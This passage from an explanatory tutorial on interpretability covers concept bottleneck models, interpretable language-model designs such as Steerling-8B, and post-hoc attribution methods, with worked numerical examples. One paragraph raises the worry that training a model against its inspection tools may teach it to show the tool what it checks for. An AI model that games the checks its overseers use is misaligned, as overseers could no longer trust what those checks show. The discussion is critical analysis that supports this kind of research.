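- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising the sum, over all examples, of *L*_Y + λ*L*_C. A small λ puts the final output ahead of the concepts.

Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3 using three concepts, each scored between 0 and 1, and *f* is linear:

severity = 1.2 × joint narrowing + 1.0 × bone spur + 0.4 × calcification

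For one X-ray, *g* gives scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25. The severity is 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.6, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.7, or grade 1. She has corrected the output without changing the network that reads images, and learned that the model would not have given grade 2 without the spur.

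Correcting a concept's value in the model does not change the patient, so the concept does not have to cause the disease for the correction to help. Swelling, in an example from Koh and colleagues, might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score could still improve the prediction.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 records of knee X-rays, with 10 concepts that radiologists had assessed, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. For the X-rays, they measured root mean square error (RMSE), roughly how far a typical prediction is from the true value. For comparison, they trained a standard network without concepts, then fitted linear probes trained to predict each concept from a weighted sum of the network's activations.

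| Model | Knee severity (RMSE) | Wrong species | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard, with probes | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task. Probes of networks trained without a bottleneck were clearly worse at recovering the concepts, which suggests that a network does not reliably learn to represent doctors' categories unless engineers train it to.

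To simulate corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a benefit to doctors would require careful human studies. Corrections also helped on birds, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of attributes, chosen in random order. They call the bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

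Accurate concepts did not guarantee useful corrections. In the knee task, corrections helped less when *f* was linear, as in the example above, than when it was a small network, although both versions were about equally accurate before correction. The researchers could not explain this difference.

In a further experiment, they pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Birds of many species have black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the joint model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

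### Leakage through the concept scores

A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry information about more than its concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that older patients tend to have worse arthritis and that the X-ray reveals their age, which is not among the model's three concepts. Joint training could lower the final error by giving real bone spurs a score of 0.9 in older patients and 0.7 in younger ones. In the linear example, this adds 0.2 to an older patient's predicted severity. Both scores round to "spur present", so a check of concept accuracy would not reveal the problem. A radiologist would attribute the whole 0.9 to the spur, when part of it came from age.

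An incomplete set of concepts encourages a model to pass other useful information through its concept scores, because that information has no other route to the output. In 2020, Koh and colleagues saw a related failure in a joint model trained on knee X-rays with λ at only 0.01. Its scores matched the true concepts less well, and replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. That would happen if *f* relied on something else in the scores, though the experiment did not identify what.

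*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three studies, two from 2021 and one from 2025, to show that real-valued scores are prone to leakage. One of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021), traced concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful. This casts doubt on whether a score labelled "wing colour" measures wing colour, but the study relied on post-hoc methods, which can themselves be unfaithful. Its finding also concerns a different fault from leakage, since a score may carry no extra information and still come from the wrong part of the picture. This can easily happen with the bird data, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network that recognises a crow by its beak can therefore report black wings without using the part of the picture that shows them.

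One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Both patients in the example would then have a bone-spur score of 1, which would remove the hint about age but also any legitimate information about how certain the network was. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed a model that predicts each concept using the ones predicted before it, which preserves connections between concepts that separate yes-or-no answers would lose.

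Later designs also use those connections when someone makes a correction. If a flaw in an X-ray produced a false bone spur, it may have raised the calcification score too, but in the simple model the radiologist has to notice and correct both. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, from 2024, learn how the concepts vary together, so correcting one can adjust the others. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adapts the idea to already-trained bottleneck models. Adjusting scores together does not by itself stop a score from carrying information beyond its concept.

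Hybrid models carry the extra information in *z*, a set of unnamed activations that bypasses the concepts, and compute ŷ = *f*(ĉ, *z*). But *z* may also contain information about bone spurs, and then correcting the bone-spur score no longer removes the spur from the calculation. Koh and colleagues suggested in 2020 training the bypass not to duplicate the concepts. Gao and colleagues report that CB-LLM, a 2025 language model with a concept layer, does this with adversarial training, which penalises *z* whenever a second network can recover the concepts from it. The contribution of *z* to the output remains unexplained, but engineers can estimate its size by blocking *z* and measuring the drop in accuracy.

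## Can large language models be built to be understandable?

A model that grades knee X-rays can manage with ten concepts, but a language model may have to continue a contract, a recipe or a computer program. Large language models are deep networks of a kind called transformers. A transformer passes the tokens of a text through many layers and ends with a hidden state *h*, a list of activations that summarises the text at one position. It then scores every token *y* in its vocabulary as a candidate for that position:

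ℓ_y = *h* · *W*_y = Σⱼ *h*ⱼ *W*_yⱼ

The *W*_yⱼ are the weights for token *y*, and a higher score makes the token more likely. This last step is a weighted sum, like the bank's loan formula, but people can't read it the same way because the activations in *h* have no names and are computed through dozens of layers.

Gao and colleagues sort the attempts to build more readable language models by five design principles:

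- **Functional transparency** uses operations whose mathematics people can inspect.
- **Concept alignment** makes internal variables correspond to concepts.
- **Representational decomposability** splits the hidden state into parts that people can change separately.
- **Explicit modularisation** divides the work among modules and records which of them handled each input.
- **Latent sparsity induction** keeps a standard architecture but trains it so that few connections or units take part in any one computation.

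The principles overlap, and researchers have tested most of the designs only on small or medium-sized models.

### Readable units, codes, senses and experts

Additive models are the classic case of functional transparency, but one curve per word would be useless in a language model because "bank" means different things in different sentences. B-cos networks change the units instead. An ordinary unit's weighted sum depends on the angle between its inputs *x* and its weights *w*. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine of that angle to a power *B*, keeping its sign:

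output = ‖*x*‖ × |cos(*x*, *w*)|^*B* × sign(cos(*x*, *w*))

With *B* = 2 and an input of length 1, the output is 1 if the input is perfectly aligned with the weights and 0.25 if it is at 60 degrees to them, where an ordinary unit would give 0.5. Only inputs that resemble the weights produce a strong output, so training pushes the weights towards the patterns that count as evidence. In 2025, Wang and colleagues converted existing language models to this form by fine-tuning them.

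For concept alignment, CB-LLM puts labelled concepts inside the model, as the knee model did. Codebook features, a method from 2024, need no labels. The model has to replace each hidden state with a combination of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list called the codebook. For example, if the hidden state is (0.9, 0.2), the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the model may use only one code, it picks (1, 0), and the later layers receive that instead of the original state. An analyst can describe what the later layers received by naming the code, then look up every passage that triggers it. The analyst still has to work out what the code means, and the experiments used relatively small models and few tasks.

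Backpack language models, from 2023, apply decomposability to word meanings. Each word has several fixed "sense vectors", and the model may only add them up with non-negative weights that depend on the context. After "the bank approved her", the score for "loan" might be

0.6 × 4.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × 3.0 = 3.2

where the three terms come from the financial sense of "bank", its riverside sense and one sense of "approved". Anyone who edits the financial sense changes its contribution in every sentence that uses it. But the weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 depend on the whole context, and the sum doesn't explain how the network arrived at them. Gao and colleagues add that sums of fixed senses may be too limited when meanings interact. A fake gun, for example, is not a gun with some fakeness added.

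Many language models already have modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Engineers usually train the router to spread the work evenly, so an expert may not correspond to any particular subject. Designs such as MONET and MxD instead make the experts so small and numerous that each might handle a single feature. They build hundreds of thousands of experts from shared parts, much as 500 first halves and 500 second halves can make 250,000 combinations. Training can easily leave many of these experts underused. The record of which experts handled a token accurately shows part of the computation, but someone still has to find out what each expert does.

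### Training with most weights at zero

Weight-sparse transformers, which Leo Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the main example of latent sparsity. They are based on the hypothesis that units respond to unrelated things because each one is connected to so many others. To understand a unit with 1,000 incoming connections, an analyst has to consider 1,000 weights. If training leaves only five of them nonzero, the analyst can trace each of those connections back to its source.

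A training program can strictly limit the number of connections by keeping only the largest weights after every update and setting the others to zero. Which connections are kept can change throughout training. Leo Gao and colleagues also imposed sparsity during training instead of pruning a finished network, which may already have spread each computation over thousands of connections.

The benefit should show up in the model's circuits, which are sets of units and connections that each carry out one task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Researchers can measure a circuit's size by deleting connections for as long as the model still performs the task, then counting what is left. Gao and colleagues report that sparse training produced compact circuits that people could interpret. They also warn that sparsity does not guarantee clear meanings, since a unit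 with five connections may still respond to several unrelated things.

Sparse models are inefficient on current hardware, which is designed to multiply full grids of numbers and gains little from scattered zeros. They also lose capability as they become sparser, and they remain hard to scale up. Leo Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse and dense models together, with linear mappings between their activations, so that features found in the sparse model could help explain the dense one. This may be a more practical use of sparse models, but it uses one model to explain another, so someone has to check that both compute things in the same way.

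### Steerling-8B's concept layer

The largest attempt at concept alignment is Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs trained with its Atlas labels. Guide Labs made all the measurements reported here. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in blanks. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, which it can fill in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it gives the model a learned representation of a missing word. They can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank, since blanks appeared throughout training.

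Between the transformer and the output scores, they inserted a layer that divides the hidden state into three parts:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

- *k̂* comes from the known concepts, which are the entries in the Atlas library. Concept *i* has an activation *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector *K*ᵢ, and *k̂* is the sum of all the *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ.
- *û* has the same form but uses about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels.
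- *ε* is the residual, whatever remains of *h* after subtracting the other two.

The output step is linear, so each token's score splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = *k̂* · *W*_y + *û* · *W*_y + *ε* · *W*_y

Suppose the score for "mortgage" is 6.5. The known concept "secured lending" might contribute 3.6, another known concept 0.4, the unknown concepts 2.0 and the residual 0.5. After a second round of training, on 150 billion tokens, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can contribute to any one score, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

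Several training objectives work together. One rewards the model for detecting the concepts that Atlas found in a chunk. Atlas labels only the chunk as a whole, so the model combines its activations *k*ₜ for the tokens *t* in the chunk into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − Πₜ(1 − *k*ₜ)

Two tokens with activations of 0.5 each give the chunk a probability of 0.75. A second objective trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones miss, and a third penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts. The team also blanked out some of the residual at random, at a rate of 10% in the first round of training and 30% in the second, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

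To limit leakage, the researchers often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the Atlas labels during the first round of training. They phased this out in the second round because no labels are available when people use the model. As a result, the language-modelling objective could still push extra information into the concept activations late in training.

### What the exact decomposition guarantees

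The three terms add up exactly to the score whatever concepts are used, because *ε* is defined as whatever remains of the original *h*. If the known part wrongly registered "gardening" in a paragraph about mortgages, the residual would change by the opposite amount. Every token's score would stay the same, and the breakdown would still be exact despite the meaningless entry. If an analyst deleted that entry and held the residual fixed, the scores would change, just as they would if she deleted a correct concept.

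The decomposition is therefore informative only if the model can do without the residual. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each score comes from the concepts:

(|*k̂* · *W*_y| + |*û* · *W*_y|) / (|*k̂* · *W*_y| + |*û* · *W*_y| + |*ε* · *W*_y|)

The average was 85.1% after the first round of training, 87.6% after the second, and 89.3% after the team trained the model to follow instructions. These figures combine known and unknown concepts, so they don't measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts with Atlas names. In the mortgage example, the measure is 6.0/6.5, or 92%, and it would still be 92% if known concepts contributed 0.1 of the 6.0 and unknown ones contributed 5.9.

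The measure can also understate the residual's contribution because it ignores signs. If the known concepts contribute 5, the unknown ones −4 and the residual 1, the score is 2. The measure is then 90%, even though the residual's contribution is half the size of the score.

Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more direct test, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the two concept channels carry most of the information needed for those benchmarks. But in a trial at a scale of about a billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues found that a model without any residual was so much less capable that they kept the residual. The two results are compatible, since a model may need the residual to train well, or for tasks outside those benchmarks.

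Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some of the unknown concepts that its researchers could identify, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. These features look sensible, but people had to find and name them after the model was trained, as they would with an ordinary model.

### Do the labels describe the concepts?

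*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post about the release, raises the more basic objection that Guide Labs may have made the model look interpretable by training its activations to match labelled concepts, without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. Such training may teach the model to produce the results the tool checks for.

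The evidence about the residual in Guide Labs' release post deals fairly well with the worry that the concept layer has little effect on the output. If most of the score passes through that layer, editing concepts changes what the model does. This doesn't rule out leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" concept also encodes gender. The breakdown still correctly predicts the effect of editing the concept, but the label is incomplete. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, but, as with the knee model, a model can detect concepts accurately and still have leakage.

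There is some evidence that the labels fit. For a sample of concepts, the team listed the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most, and a language model rated how well those tokens matched the label. The ratings averaged 3.73 out of 5 after the first round of training, although no objective in that round directly tied concept vectors to particular words. Many of the matches could still be poor, and because the language model was given only the top tokens, it could easily have missed a second meaning.

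Steering is a harder test. The team adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers and checks whether the text moves towards that concept. They tried this on 72 random concepts, with a language model scoring the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after first round | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Prompt describing the concept, after first round | 0.91 | 1.59 |
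| Steering, after first round | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after second round | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly worked, so many of the vectors do push the text towards their labels. But after the first round, the concept layer failed to register about a third of the concepts at any strength, particularly rare ones. The second round included exercises that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for producing words associated with it, so the later scores partly reflect training for the test. Describing the concept in a prompt produced much better text than steering, and its combined score was about the same as steering's after the second round (1.156 against 1.148).

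Even perfect labels would explain only the last step of the model's computation. The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters, and almost all the rest belong to the transformer that determines which concepts are activated. A user can learn that "secured lending" raised the score for "mortgage", but not how the transformer activated that concept in the first place. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

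The release post promises to show which training data "drove the output", but the technical report says that the system finds similar passages and does not estimate whether they influenced the output.

### Does the concept layer cost more as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of compute. One pair used diffusion and the other was autoregressive, meaning it predicted one token at a time from left to right, as most language models do. At each of four compute budgets, they trained four to six model sizes and estimated which size gave the lowest loss, a measure of error. They then fitted a curve in which the lowest loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative power.

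For the autoregressive models, the power was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it, so ten times more compute would reduce the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For the diffusion models, the powers were −0.053 and −0.072. On these curves, the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The researchers don't take that literally, because the concept library stays the same size at every scale. It makes up about 89% of the smallest model, which has 10 million parameters in its transformer. This puts the smaller models at a disadvantage that shrinks as the models grow, which makes the improvement look steeper.

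Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer worsens performance by a small, fixed amount. Their experiments suggest that this amount didn't grow over the range they tested. They are weaker evidence of how large it would be at 8 billion parameters, because the team had no model of that size trained on the same data without a concept layer. The team's best fit also predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the 2.72 it achieved.

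A more surprising claim is that larger models become easier to understand. In the small models, all four of the team's interpretability measures improved with compute: concept detection, the share of the score from concepts, the match between vectors and labels, and the separation of known from unknown concepts. The first three came out close to their predicted values in Steerling-8B. The result for separation is much less convincing. Lower values mean better separation, and Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit based on compute alone. But a second fit, which treated model size and training tokens separately and matched the small models better, had predicted 0.62. The value then rose to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions, and they concede that the known and unknown concepts overlapped more afterwards.

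The team designed the layer to have the properties these four measures assess, and three of the measures were training objectives or close to one. Larger models are better at most things they are trained to do. The team did not test whether people could predict, check or correct a larger model more easily than a smaller one.

### How capable are these models?

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which by their estimate used 2 to 16 times more training compute. The table gives average scores, in percent, on seven tests for the base models and on six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions:

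| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

They describe the base model as within about 10% of the others' average. The six others average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average and 23% below the best. For the instruction versions, the gap is about 26%. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports or other published sources, so the testing conditions may differ.

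Some of the gap has causes other than the model's interpretable design. The team used less compute and trained for too long on text with most of the words blanked out, which lowered scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also included too little mathematics and code. The second round of training fixed much of this, raising the score on a test of school mathematics from 14.0% to 44.4%. A better-run project might have closed more of the gap with the same concept layer.

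Steerling-8B was trained at far below frontier scale, using about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as many. The projection that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model is calculated from parameter counts and assumes that the concept library doesn't grow, but Guide Labs hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts.

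Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make a stronger claim about capability. They derive model designs from a formal account of interpretability and report that language models built this way match equivalent opaque ones with no compromise on interpretability. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is "an artefact of model design". Their comparison with equivalent opaque models is more informative than Guide Labs' comparison with models trained on other data, because it comes closer to isolating the effect of the design.

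But the conclusion is broader than such a comparison can support. Part of the argument is theoretical, that a model can satisfy the conditions for interpretability and still be able to represent any pattern that an opaque model could. Training also has to find those patterns with a practical amount of data and compute, and matching an opaque model's results at one scale doesn't guarantee matching them at another. "No compromise" also refers only to the conditions that Barbiero and colleagues chose. One of them is that a model must use each concept as its user does, which for a language model requires checking thousands of labels like those in Atlas.

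## How are trained models interpreted?

Once the bank has trained a network, it can run the network on any applicant, real or invented. If the bank owns the network, it can also read every weight and activation. Post-hoc methods use this access to explain a finished model without changing how it makes decisions. Some need only the model's outputs, while others need its weights or activations.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

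A feature attribution assigns each input a number for its contribution to one output. For the bank's three-weight formula, these contributions are easy to calculate once the bank has chosen a baseline, which is the input used for comparison. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who earns 40, owes 15, has held her job for 5 years and scores 1.1. An applicant who earns 50, owes 10 and has held her job for 3 years scores 1.6. Her higher income contributes 0.4 to the difference of 0.5, her lower debt contributes 0.5 and her shorter time in the job contributes −0.4. If the baseline applicant earned 60 instead, the contribution of her income would be negative.

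A deep network has no single weight for each input, so the natural substitute is the gradient, ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ. This is the rate at which the output *F* changes when input *i* changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software can calculate all the gradients in one backward pass through the network, but they describe only the slope at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

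*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution assigns *x* zero importance, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Similarly, if income above 40 has no further effect on the output of the bank's network, the gradient-based attribution for an applicant's income of 90 will be zero.

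The profit example from the 2017 tutorial shows a related problem. Profit is *a* × *p* × *c*, where *a* is an exchange rate, *p* the price of a book and *c* the number of books sold. It rises from 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 to 5 × 2 × 4 = 40, a gain of 28. Each quantity rises by 1, so its estimated contribution equals its gradient. As before, the gradients at the start are 3, 12 and 4, which sum to 19 and leave 9 of the gain unexplained. The gradients at the end are 8, 20 and 10, which sum to 38, or 10 more than the gain.

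Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

At a fraction *t* of the way through the year, the three quantities are 4 + *t*, 1 + *t* and 3 + *t*. The gradient for the exchange rate is the product of the other two, so its attribution is

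∫₀¹ (1 + *t*)(3 + *t*) d*t* = 3 + 2 + 1/3 ≈ 5.33

| Quantity | Changed alone | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, 4 to 5 | 3 | 5.33 |
| Price, 1 to 2 | 12 | 15.83 |
| Books sold, 3 to 4 | 4 | 6.83 |
| Total | 19 | 28 (after rounding) |

The total equals *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. For a real network, the software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

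Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The method changes the quantities one at a time, credits each with the resulting gain, and averages over every possible order. The exchange rate adds 3 if it changes first, 6 if only the price has already changed, 4 if only the sales have, and 8 if it changes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average is (3 + 3 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8)/6, or 5.33 again. For *M* inputs, the general formula is

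φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over all sets of inputs that leave out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values.

The two methods agree on all three quantities because profit is a simple product. The missing 9 consists of 3 from the rate and price rising together, 4 from price and sales, 1 from rate and sales, and 1 from all three. Both methods split each of these equally among the quantities involved.

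Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

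### What attributions leave open

Supporters of both methods defend them with axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider explanations that add up a contribution for each input. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- The contributions add up to the model's output.
- A missing input contributes nothing.
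- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar argument for integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. So each method is the only one that satisfies its own axioms, but the proofs don't show which axioms suit the bank's purpose.

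The axioms also don't specify what it means for an input to be missing. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values, uses the average output among cases that share the known inputs. Suppose half the applicants live in the north and earn 60, the other half live in the south and earn 20, and the network's score is 0.04 × income. A northern applicant scores 2.4, which is 0.8 above the average of 1.6. Her address alone is enough to predict her score, so SHAP attributes 0.4 to her income and 0.4 to her address, even though the network ignores address.

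Lundberg and Lee's practical approximations can instead treat the inputs as independent. Her income is then credited with the whole 0.8 and her address with nothing, which describes the network correctly. But the calculation involves running the network on well-paid southerners, who don't exist in the records, and a network may behave strangely on inputs unlike any in its training data. An exact calculation is also impractical with many inputs. Even 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually has to sample them.

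The analyst has to choose a baseline for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures. Their formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. If a network recognises a crow by its black wings, the map of important pixels may leave the wings out.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They won't fail in every case, but a good-looking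 attribution doesn't guarantee a correct inference about the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, because running the model repeatedly may then answer it better. The bookseller's price received 15.83 of the credit for last year's gain. If she wants to know what raising the price by another 1 would add, assuming sales don't fall, she can compute 5 × 3 × 4 = 60, a gain of 20.

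### Tracing an output to training examples

Influence functions attribute an output to training examples instead of inputs. The obvious way to measure how much one past borrower affected the bank's network is to delete her record, retrain and compare, but nobody can afford to do this for every record. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. If *L* is the loss and *n* the number of training examples, removing example *z* changes the loss on a new case *z*′ by approximately

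(1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradients ∇*L* show how each example's loss would change with the parameters. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive result means the example helped, because the loss would rise without it.

A simple example is a model that predicts the same value, θ, for everyone and has half the squared error as its loss. With training values of 2, 4 and 9, the best θ is their average, 5. *H* is 1, and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The method estimates that removing the 9 would shift θ by −4/3, to 3.67, but retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate is poor because the removed record is a third of the data. With 1,000 records and the same gradient, the estimated and true shifts would both be about −0.004.

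Kim and Doshi-Velez's tutorial includes a 2017 example in which the method picked out the training images that most helped two different kinds of model classify the same picture. The method is much harder to apply to large networks because *H* has an entry for every pair of parameters, which means about 151 million entries for the bank's small network and 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 8 billion parameters. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied an approximation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they could search only part of the training data. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue of deep networks, so the estimate may not match the result of retraining.

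### Imitating the model with a simpler one

A surrogate model can imitate a complex model on all inputs or only on those close to one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain how a model classified a document, LIME proceeds as follows:

1. Delete random words from the document to make thousands of variants.
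2. Run the model on each variant.
3. Give more weight to variants that resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of a few words.

In symbols, LIME looks for a simple model *g* that minimises

Σ_z π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the complex model, *z* is a variant, *z*′ lists the words in that variant, π(*z*) is the variant's weight, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ω limits *g* to a chosen number of words. Because LIME uses only a model's outputs, the bank could apply it to a network bought from a supplier who keeps the network's weights secret.

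Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was 94% accurate on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. This is a convincing case for the method because anyone can confirm the finding by counting words.

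LIME's results depend on several choices, including how quickly the weight falls with distance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling adds uncertainty, so a second run may produce a different list. Some reasons also can't be expressed as the presence or absence of words or image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", a label that no single patch explains. They suggest measuring how well *g* fits the variants and showing users the result.

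Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the analyst drops the penalty and uses a particular formula for the weights. LIME's original weights do not produce Shapley values.

To build a global surrogate, the bank runs its network on many applicants and trains a small decision tree to predict the network's scores instead of what the borrowers later did. It then measures how often the tree and the network agree on new applicants. Even if they agree on 95% of applicants, the other 5% could be exactly the ones the network treats unfairly.

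Distillation uses the same procedure, usually to make a model smaller and cheaper. The small model, or student, typically learns from the large model's probabilities by minimising

−Σₖ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities that the large model and the student give to answer *k*. If the large model rates a picture 70% dog, 25% wolf and 5% cat, the student also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf. But the student is often another neural network, which may be no easier to read. Kim and Doshi-Velez warn that a simpler model may not exist at all, or may not be interpretable.

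A surrogate could agree with the original model on all of the bank's records and still base its predictions on different factors. If income and address always go together in those records, a tree that splits on one can exactly imitate a network that relies on the other. The bank can improve the test by running both models on invented applicants whose incomes and addresses don't go together in the usual way.

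Two models may give the same output for every possible input and still work differently, just as one person may calculate 6 × 4 by adding four sixes while another remembers the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical results for any two networks that compute the same function. This is sensible for finding out which inputs mattered, but it means that attributions can't show how a network reached its output. To learn that, researchers have to look at the hidden layers.

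### Finding information in the hidden layers

Linear probes, which Koh and colleagues used to look for concepts in ordinary networks, are the simplest way to search hidden layers. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum to a probability. The bank could collect activations for 5,000 applicants whose ages it knows and train a probe to predict who is over 60. If the probe works on new applicants, the activations contain information about age.

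A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. Suppose one activation, *h*₁, tracks debt, another, *h*₂, tracks age, and the final score is 3*h*₁ + 0*h*₂. A probe could recover age perfectly from *h*₂, but setting *h*₂ to zero would not change any score. The probe learned its own weights from the labels, and they don't have to match the network's weights. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

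Probes also find only what researchers think to look for, and they need labelled examples of it. Kim and Doshi-Velez noted in 2017 that such labels are often unavailable and it was unclear whether to study single neurons, whole layers or something in between. Sparse autoencoders address both difficulties because they need no labels and are trained to find directions in the space of activations, each of which may combine many neurons.

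A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. It calculates a strength for each feature *j* and then reconstructs the activations:

*s*ⱼ = max(0, *e*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ)

*ĥ* = *c* + Σⱼ *s*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Training adjusts the vectors *e*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ and the constants *b*ⱼ and *c* to minimise, on average,

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σⱼ *s*ⱼ

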